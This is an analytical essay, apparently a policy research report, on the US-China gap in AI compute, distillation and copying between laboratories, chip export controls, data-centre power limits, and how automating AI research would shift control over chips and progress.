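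Many of these models are open-weight, meaning the developer publishes the parameters and anyone with the hardware can run the model. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found in June that the best open-weight models had been four months behind the best closed ones since January, a slightly longer lag than in October 2025. The lag is longer for some skills. On an index of hacking ability in October 2026, the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier.

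Developers' own estimates are more pessimistic. According to the leaked minutes, DeepSeek believes it trails the leading American companies by 12 to 18 months. When the minutes became public in July, DeepSeek's best model was 13 points behind the leader on the index, or about 11 months, which is close to the company's own estimate. Within three weeks, DeepSeek had released updated models that cut the gap to about six months. This suggests that the lag on the index partly depends on how recently a developer has updated its model.

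The index may also overstate how well followers compare with the leaders, because followers can tune their models to well-known benchmarks and the index covers only public models. The leaders have kept some of their best models private. OpenAI and Anthropic have also both released stronger models since August.

Ryan Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, estimates how much compute two recent Chinese models needed. LongCat 2.0, which the delivery company Meituan trained on more than 50,000 Chinese chips, took about 10^25 operations. Moonshot's Kimi K3 took perhaps 2.4 times as many. The extra compute should add about 6 points on the index, but LongCat performs about as well as models that score 143 to 145, at least 12 points below Kimi K3. Moonshot hasn't disclosed how much text it used, so Cunningham assumed the same amount as for LongCat, and the ratio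 could be higher. Even so, Moonshot probably got much more out of its chips than Meituan did.

### How laboratories with few chips keep up

In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI considers three ways for a developer to overcome a tenfold disadvantage in compute. The developer can find better algorithms, copy its rivals' methods or train its models on its rivals' outputs. Each closes the gap only if it helps the smaller laboratory more than the larger one.

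Small laboratories also innovate. DeepSeek developed a simpler way of training models to reason, and a version of attention, the mechanism that lets a model draw on earlier text, that needs much less memory. Laboratories short of chips have good reason to try risky ideas that save compute, while those with huge training runs lose more if an untested idea fails. But large laboratories can test more ideas and usually pay better. OpenAI and Google produced most of the biggest advances, including reasoning models and modern language models based on the Transformer. Some of the best ideas also save more compute in larger runs. Epoch therefore guesses that large laboratories innovate faster than small ones, and the record of who has led the index supports that.

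Other teams can quickly copy a result once it is public. After Google DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team built a similar one within seven months from limited public information. Its system scored 80% on a measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2, and used about half the compute. Several laboratories released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took about a tenth of o1's training compute, although its figure for o1 is speculative. Epoch has also heard unofficially that Anthropic reproduced the method about two weeks after OpenAI announced it.

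Ideas spread through published research as well as through gossip and job changes, and China's developers publish a lot. In *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission on China, Luong (2026) argues that this openness lets Chinese laboratories innovate close to the frontier with limited compute, because they can build on each other's work. By March 2026, other developers had made more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models.

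Copying also helps larger laboratories, which read the same papers as smaller ones and hire from them. A follower has to train its own model, which might take three months, while the leader keeps improving. Copying doesn't remove the need for experiments either, since MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more on them than on final training runs. Epoch doubts that copying could make up for having a tenth of the compute.

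Training on a rival's outputs helps followers most. In this method, often called distillation, a developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. MiniMax allegedly collected at least 10 million exchanges. If each had about 10,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), that would be 100 billion tokens, about 25 times what DeepSeek used to distill R1 into smaller models.

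The evidence on how much compute distillation saves is patchy. Olmo 3, an open model whose training included distillation, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. GPT-5 mini probably has several times fewer parameters than GPT-5, yet it scored 145.9 on the index, only about four points below the larger model. Epoch concludes that distillation can save several times the compute, but probably not ten times. This fits the fivefold to tenfold advantage that Z.ai and MiniMax seem to have had from all sources combined.

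Distillation works less well as the new model gets smaller. DeepSeek-R1 scored 71.5% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions. A distilled model with nearly as many active parameters scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. Distilled models may also do well on particular benchmarks while knowing less overall. To reason well in many settings, a model probably has to learn by trial and error, and for that a follower needs its own compute and practice environments.

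### What Chinese developers say limits them

Chinese developers mostly blame a lack of compute for trailing American laboratories. According to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*, Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen team, said American laboratories have 10 to 100 times as much compute. Egypt Independent reports that he put China's chances below 20% and called even that very optimistic. Tang Jie, who founded the company now called Z.ai, has said the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

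In the leaked minutes, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, says, "The biggest gap between us and the US lies in resources," and attributes differences in talent and models to compute. He estimates that the largest current models have about 800 billion active parameters, while China's most advanced have tens of billions. He says DeepSeek couldn't train a model of the larger size even if it spent all its new funding on compute.

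Neither Liang nor DeepSeek has confirmed the minutes are genuine. Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, report that DeepSeek suspended its next funding round days after the remarks spread, which suggests that the company took the leak seriously. If Liang did say these things, he was speaking to investors whose money would buy chips, so he had a reason to stress the shortage.

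A longer version of his answers, also unconfirmed, is less simple. In The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting*, he says that about half of DeepSeek's core researchers are labelling data, and that solving AI currently comes down to this work. At one point he says the limit is the cost of high-quality labelling, and at another he says it is time, and that neither more money nor more chips would speed up the work. He expects Chinese companies to largely solve the problem within a year. He also says that exploratory research needs ideas and hardly any chips.

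These remarks are compatible if the number of chips limits how large a model DeepSeek can train, while the supply of good data limits how much it can improve a model of a given size. The July update fits this explanation. DeepSeek kept the size and design of its V4 Flash model but trained it further after the main run, and it scored 5 points higher than the larger V4-Pro from April.

Liang thinks talent will be the easiest shortage to fix, because people can learn the work in two or three years. He also says China has too many companies building the same kind of model, which leaves each with fewer chips, and he expects three or four to survive. Consolidation would give each survivor more compute without any new chips, but fewer laboratories would be learning from one another.

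### Which routes would survive automation

The best Chinese models trailed the leaders on the public index by 8.6 points at the end of 2025 and by 5.2 points in mid-August 2026. Over roughly the same period, the share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads rose from under 1% to 26%. If AI-assisted research were already increasing the leaders' advantage, the gap should have widened. But the benefits of automated research would appear first in models that the public can't use.

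Finding better algorithms would become harder for a small laboratory once AI did the research. Today a developer with few chips can hire brilliant people. After automation, a laboratory with a twentieth of the leader's compute would have a twentieth of its automated researchers, even if their models were equally good. Epoch warns that this could widen the capability gap even if the compute gap stayed the same. DeepSeek evidently hopes to benefit from automation too, since Liang says the first purpose of each new model is to help build the next.

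Copying between laboratories would depend less on people. A researcher who changes jobs brings along what many colleagues have learned. If AI systems made most of the discoveries, fewer people would know the details, and a laboratory could restrict access to the records. But those records would be complete, so one employee with access could copy years of experiments in an afternoon, including results that no human at the company had studied. Automation could therefore reduce the steady flow of ideas between companies while making a single leak or theft far more valuable.

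Companies might also publish fewer ideas. Alibaba has kept its best models closed since mid-2024, and Meta has moved away from its earlier commitment to open releases. A company whose automated researchers find a way to save a lot of compute has a strong reason to keep it secret, because the same idea would help any rival with chips.

Rebuilding a method from public clues should get easier. A follower that knows something is possible could have many agents search for a way to do it, read every relevant paper and write the test code. The academic team needed seven months to build its version of AlphaFold 2, and coding agents now do much of that kind of work well. The follower would still need chips to find out which guesses were right. If it had to test large models, its shortage of chips would slow it at the same point as today.

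If progress sped up, a follower that stayed four months behind the frontier would face a larger gap in capability. At the pace of the past two years, the frontier advances about 3.5 points during three months spent training a copy. If it moved twice as fast, as METR found for Anthropic's models, it would advance 7 points in the same three months, and the follower's capability gap would double.

Followers can keep distilling the leaders' best models for as long as the leaders sell access to them. Distillation might become more useful, because a model that can do research could give its customers new methods as well as answers to train on. If the leaders kept their strongest models for internal use, followers would have to learn from older ones. But a company that did this would give up the revenue that pays for much of its compute.

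## What the shift would mean for control of chips and energy

Governments already decide which companies may buy advanced AI chips, and a few cloud companies decide who may rent them. If AI systems did the research, these decisions would also determine how many AI researchers each country and company could run. Whoever controlled chips would have some control over the pace of discovery. How much would depend on how fast AI was improving and on whether compute, better software or human judgement mattered most.

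### A share of chips as a share of researchers

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Suppose the two countries had equally good algorithms and equally many researchers, σ was 1, and compute had a weight of three quarters, roughly its share of research spending at MiniMax and Z.ai. China's research effort would then be 23% of America's. After full automation it would be 14%, the same as the ratio of chips.

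Compute already has most of the weight in this example, so automation widens the gap only moderately. It has a larger effect on China's options for narrowing the gap. Today China could train or attract more researchers, and doubling their number would raise its effort from 23% of America's to 27%. After automation, extra people would add almost nothing, so China would need more chips or better algorithms.

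The same reasoning applies to anyone who can cut, tax or grant compute. Halving a laboratory's chips would lower its research effort by about 40% today and by 50% after automation. A 25% tax on compute would raise the cost of a given amount of research by 18% today and by 25% after automation. According to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*, a blog post by a data-centre supplier, the US government already charges a similar tax, a 25% tariff on the Nvidia H200 chips that Chinese companies may now buy.

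Grants could matter most to people who have few chips. If a gigawatt could run the equivalent of a million office workers, as Dwarkesh Patel supposes, a government grant of ten megawatts would give a university the equivalent of 10,000 workers.

### Chips that exist and chips still to be made

Epoch AI finds that the total computing capacity of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If that continues, about 70% of the capacity available a year from now has yet to be built.

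Growth may be slowing. According to more recent figures from Epoch AI, the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. If additions keep growing about 2.5-fold a year, the total stock will eventually grow at about the same rate.

| Time from now | Share of compute that doesn't exist yet, at 3.3× a year | At 2.5× a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
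| 3 months | 26% | 20% |
| 6 months | 45% | 37% |
| 1 year | 70% | 60% |
| 2 years | 91% | 84% |
| 3 years | 97% | 94% |

Companies have already reserved some chips that haven't been made yet. Anthropic, for example, contracts for capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. A government that wants to influence next year's supply would therefore have to override existing contracts as well as set rules for new sales.

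If AI progress accelerated within months, the chips already running would matter most. At the eightfold speed-up that Forethought expects from full automation, software efficiency could double about eight times in three months, while the world's stock of chips grew by a third. Halving the supply of new chips would leave that stock only 13% smaller at the end of the three months. Control over AI progress would lie with whoever ran the data centres, knew the algorithms and held the models' weights, or parameters.

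Over three years, the same policy would leave the stock about half the size it would otherwise have been. Control would then shift to the companies that make chips and the governments that regulate them. IAPS estimates that Nvidia has 80% to 95% of the AI chip market and that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips. TSMC depends on machines from the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the equipment that prints the finest circuit patterns. IAPS argues that the production of advanced AI chips is even more concentrated today than oil production was in 1941, when the United States cut off oil to Japan.

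AI chips also need very fast memory, so the companies that make it have similar power. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese company Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that this figure could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory. Even if Huawei designed a better chip, it might be unable to make it in large numbers. Epoch AI also estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to semiconductor supply shocks.

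### When power is the limit and when chips are

A data centre needs both chips and electricity, so whichever arrives later delays it. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, developers can build one of the largest sites from empty land in under two years. Since 2024, the record for computing capacity at a single site has grown about 3.3-fold a year (doubling every seven months), while the record for power capacity has grown about 2.3-fold (doubling every ten). Most of the difference comes from chips, which deliver about 1.4 times as much compute from the same power each year. Using earlier data, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that performance grew 2.5-fold a year and power needs grew twofold, which implies that compute per unit of power grew only 1.25-fold a year.

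If a company couldn't get any more power, it could increase its compute only by replacing its old chips with more efficient ones. Even if it replaced all of them every year, its compute would grow by a factor of only 1.25 to 1.4 a year. After one year it would have less than half the compute it would have had at the usual 3.3-fold growth.

How soon power is available matters more than its price. At $80 a megawatt-hour, a megawatt running all year costs about $0.7 million, while Dylan Patel puts the yearly cost of a megawatt of computing capacity at $10 million to $15 million. Doubling the price of electricity would add 5% to 7% to the cost of compute. This fits Epoch AI's judgement in April 2026 that a prolonged crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could slow data centre expansion but probably wouldn't derail the build-out.

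A local council that refuses a permit, or a utility that takes years to connect a site to the grid, can slow an AI company more than an electricity supplier that raises its prices. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in *The Economist* that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Developers have cancelled $85 billion of projects in the past three years. Epoch AI puts investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking at 1.4% of American GDP in early 2026, or more than $400 billion a year. The cancelled projects are therefore worth about a fifth of one year's spending, enough to slow some companies but not to limit the whole industry.

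The shortage of compute is easier to see. Epoch AI found in June 2026 that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. IAPS reports that a flagship Nvidia chip costs three times as much as one did five years earlier, after inflation. The higher price is only weak evidence that chips are scarcer than power. If power were the only limit, companies would have little reason to pay more for chips they couldn't plug in, but a flagship chip today also does far more than its predecessor.

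China's problem is mainly a shortage of chips. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI. In testimony published by the Hudson Institute, a think tank, David Feith says Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best. Cheap electricity would let China run less efficient chips at a reasonable cost, but only if it could make enough of them. Feith cites an estimate that in 2026 Huawei will make only 1% to 2% as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States.

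Money could eventually limit both chips and power. Epoch AI's study of Anthropic concluded in August 2026 that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. But it found that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations by the third quarter of 2026. Four more doublings of AI infrastructure spending would take it from 1.4% to 22% of American GDP. If compute growth depends on spending continuing to double rapidly, it can't last for many years unless AI makes the economy much larger.

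### Export controls under each argument

The United States has changed its rules on chip sales to China many times. It imposed sweeping restrictions in October 2022 and tightened them a year later, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a worldwide licence requirement, but the Trump administration never enforced it, so Chinese companies could legally rent Nvidia chips in other countries, such as Malaysia and Singapore.

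In late 2025 President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires the government to review licence applications for such chips case by case, instead of presuming it will refuse them. The rule caps shipments of each product to China and Macau at half the amount sold for use in the United States. According to Reuters, the administration approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026.

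A BIS rule from November 2026 targets the renting of compute by requiring a licence for chips going to any data centre in the world that gives Chinese companies access to more than a set amount. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), the limit is equivalent to about 750 H100s, and the rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

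The rule could remove a lot of China's compute. Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that rented foreign chips supply about 24% of that compute and smuggled chips about 22%. Assuming that doubling compute adds about 4.5 points on Epoch's index, losing the rented chips would lower the average Chinese developer's score by 1.8 points, or about six weeks of progress at the frontier. Losing the smuggled chips as well would lower it by about 4 points in total, or three and a half months. Alibaba and ByteDance would probably lose more than the average because they rent chips in Malaysia.

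Licensed sales could cancel out this effect. Based on ChinaTalk's estimate of China's total compute, the rented chips equal roughly 670,000 H100s. The new rule counts an H200 as about one H100. If all of the nearly 900,000 approved chips were that powerful and reached China, they would add more compute than the rule took away. Some may never arrive, but it is hard to tell whether American policy as a whole is currently reducing China's compute supply.

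Enforcement is also uncertain. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives estimates of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents for the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Mint reports that only eight American export-control officers worked abroad last year, and that the number should reach 20 by the end of 2026. When one of them visited a warehouse in Southeast Asia, the company showed him dummy servers with stickers peeled from the real ones, according to an indictment.

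Congress may add new rules. The American Action Forum lists several bills on chips and remote access, including the Chip Security Act. Reuters reports that Nvidia has built software that can show which country a chip is in, but opposes a law requiring such technology.

If compute decides nearly everything, controls on chips would matter even more after automation than they do now. A country that lost a quarter of its research chips would also lose a quarter of its automated researchers. The November rule might also help American companies. Companies have invested more than $30 billion in data centres in Malaysia and neighbouring countries, and Mint reports that operators there may have to cut prices to attract new customers, many of whom would probably be American. The controls would have to start years before automation, though, because the chips a country has by then will have been bought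 over many years.

Chip controls may come too late to matter if software improves within months, and they may also push Chinese developers to find more efficient methods. BOFIT (2026), a publication of the Bank of Finland's research institute on emerging economies, says that Chinese firms have responded to the restrictions with their own innovations. IAPS replies that if having less compute were an advantage overall, companies would be selling their chips and countries would be taxing chip imports.

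I think IAPS is right about the overall effect, but a shortage could still lead a laboratory to find a method that better-supplied rivals miss. The returns to research would have to be far above Forethought's median estimate for that method to outweigh the shortage.

Controls would matter least if human judgement or data stayed scarce. Luong argues that China's open models reduce the compute needed to use AI well, so Chinese manufacturers can collect valuable industrial data without the best chips. In written testimony to a US House committee, Kyle Chan says that Chinese policymakers and companies are focusing on model efficiency, AI adoption, and connecting AI to the physical world. American controls might slow China's largest training runs without stopping it from gathering the data that mattered most. In the remarks attributed to him, DeepSeek's founder blames both chips and data labelling,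 which fits either view.

### Who would hold power inside a country

According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Among the companies that build the best models, the five with the most compute together used about 30% of the world's total.

The leading laboratories' share of the world's compute could grow quickly. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in 2025 while the world's stock tripled. At those rates, OpenAI's share would rise from about 9% to about 21% in three years, though most of the chips would probably still belong to others.

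Renting chips would be riskier for a laboratory that had automated its research, because losing a data centre would also mean losing the researchers that ran on it. Today the laboratory would still have its human researchers, who could work with another supplier. The owner might also be a competitor. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner of the Colossus 1 data centre and Anthropic as its user. If SpaceXAI's own automated researchers could make better use of those chips, it might not renew the contract.

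The owners also need customers, which limits their power over the laboratories. A cloud company that turned Anthropic away would lose the rental income unless it could use the chips equally well itself. Few cloud companies have models good enough to do that.

The United States can already refuse export licences for chips, and its officials could restrict the electricity or permits that data centres need. It could also find a highly automated AI company easier to take over. If a government seized an ordinary AI company, the company's best people might resign, but a company whose research ran on chips would keep working as long as someone had the weights and the passwords.

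The same change would make it harder for staff to check managers. A laboratory today depends on many people who can refuse to do something, resign or tell journalists what is happening. If a handful of people could run a whole research laboratory, as OpenAI's chief scientist predicts, fewer people could notice or stop a bad decision. Managers might replace staff simply because AI was cheaper, and only later find that nobody was left who could challenge them.

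Staff might gain power before they lose it. In Tadepalli's model, an additional person is most valuable when AI can do most, but not all, of the research. Employees who wanted rules on how a company could use its automated researchers would therefore have the most bargaining power while the company still needed them to finish automating the work. After that, they would have to rely on laws or the goodwill of managers.

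A laboratory could also assign thousands of automated researchers to review its decisions and look for safety problems, and hire more people to study the results. But if the managers under review controlled the chips, they could switch off the reviewers or change their instructions. An independent auditor with its own compute would be a better safeguard.

Cunningham and colleagues warn that laboratories with similar technical skill could end up with very different capabilities if progress accelerated. They also suggest that rapid change could temporarily give political elites more power, which they might use to take control of institutions. This would be a bigger danger if progress took months rather than years, because courts, parliaments and regulators would have less time to respond.

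### Limiting compute to slow development

People who want to slow AI development often focus on chips because chips are physical objects that only a few companies can make. Large data centres are also hard to hide. Epoch AI estimates that its database, which draws on satellite images and building permits, covers 44% of the world's AI compute at 86 sites. An international inspector with access to electricity records and chip sales could probably find much more of that compute.

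Inspectors would find it harder to tell what the chips were being used for, because the same data centre can serve customers in the morning and run automated researchers in the afternoon. A limit on total compute would be easier to check than a limit on research, but it would also affect hospitals, businesses and others not involved in the research.

The effect of limiting chips would depend on what drove progress. If experiments or large training runs were essential, stopping the supply of new chips would slow progress more and more as ideas got harder to find. If software progress could keep accelerating on its own, a freeze on new chips wouldn't be enough to stop it, and a government would have to reduce the number of chips laboratories already use.

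In Forethought's model, halving a laboratory's chips slows its progress by about a third. To undo an eightfold speed-up from automation, a government would have to halve them about five times, leaving the laboratory with 3% of its original compute. Setting rules before automation would be much easier than slowing progress afterwards.

A pause on research could also make later progress faster if companies kept buying chips. If the stock grew 3.3-fold during a one-year pause, laboratories that then put the same share of their chips into research would have 3.3 times as much research compute. Under Forethought's assumptions, their progress would resume at about twice its pre-pause speed. Pausing chip purchases too would avoid this, but it would cost chip makers and cloud companies much more money.

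One country could slow down alone for a while. If the United States had seven times China's compute and stopped adding chips, while China's stock grew 3.3-fold a year, China would catch up in about 20 months. China couldn't expand its stock that fast using only its own chips, because Huawei makes so few. Export controls would therefore give the United States more time to slow down safely. They could also make China less willing to join an agreement, because it would have to accept a large disadvantage in chips.

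Cunningham and colleagues point out that if compute remains important, even minor obstacles to releasing models will reduce the revenue that pays for more compute. A rule that delayed new models until they passed a safety test could therefore slow research, even if it didn't regulate research or chips.

### Wider access, stolen models and the gains to users

Better hardware and algorithms make it cheaper to train a model of any given quality, so chip controls can delay others' access to a capability but can't prevent it forever. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) calls this the access effect. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later another company claimed to match it for a tenth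 of the price.

The same improvements also let the biggest spenders train better models, which Pilz and colleagues call the performance effect. Suppose algorithms become three times as efficient every year and hardware gives twice as much compute per dollar every two years. A developer with a tenth of the leader's budget could match the leader's present model in about 19 months. But if the leader kept spending ten times as much, it would stay about 15 points ahead on Epoch's index. Smaller developers would keep gaining abilities that the leader already had.

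Pilz and colleagues also consider cases where the leader's advantage would shrink. Some tasks have a ceiling, so a better model adds almost nothing once an ordinary one is good enough. Handwritten digit classifiers, for example, have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s. For dangerous abilities, the number of people who can reach a certain level may matter more than the size of the leader's advantage. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon is dangerous even if the leading laboratory has a far better model.

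Pilz and colleagues recommend that governments pay particular attention to the largest users of compute. Those companies will probably discover dangerous abilities first, which gives everyone else some time to prepare. Automated research could shorten that period by making algorithms improve faster, or lengthen it if the leading companies kept their discoveries secret.

Someone could also steal a model's weights and avoid the cost of the research and experiments as well as the final training run. Chip controls would not prevent this. The Spectator Australia's *China’s theft of American AI tech is becoming more brazen* (2026), an opinion article, reports that the White House has accused China of "industrial-scale" theft of know-how from American AI laboratories. Know-how is not the same as model weights, but a thief could find both valuable.

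A thief would still need chips to run the model. If China had a seventh of America's compute and stole the best American model, it could run only a seventh as many automated researchers. With λ at 0.8, it would improve the model about a fifth as fast as the Americans. To keep up, it would have to steal each new version or learn enough from the stolen one to find much better algorithms. Theft would matter most, and protecting the weights would be most urgent, if software could improve very quickly on a small number of chips.

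A final objection is that people who use AI may gain more from it than people who own the chips. Countries that used oil to build cars and factories often benefited more than countries that only sold it. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study by Erik Brynjolfsson and others that used online experiments to estimate that people get substantially more value from AI chatbots than AI companies earn from them. If that continued, a country with few chips could still become much richer by using other countries' models well.

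Businesses have been slower to benefit. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. But the executives expected productivity to rise by an average of 1.4% over the next three. These figures suggest that a country might gain more from helping its businesses use the AI they already have than from buying more chips.

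If a few companies kept their best automated researchers for themselves, everyone else would have to wait for the discoveries to reach them as products. If research ran on chips, owning more chips would matter most to a country that couldn't rely on buying access from someone else.
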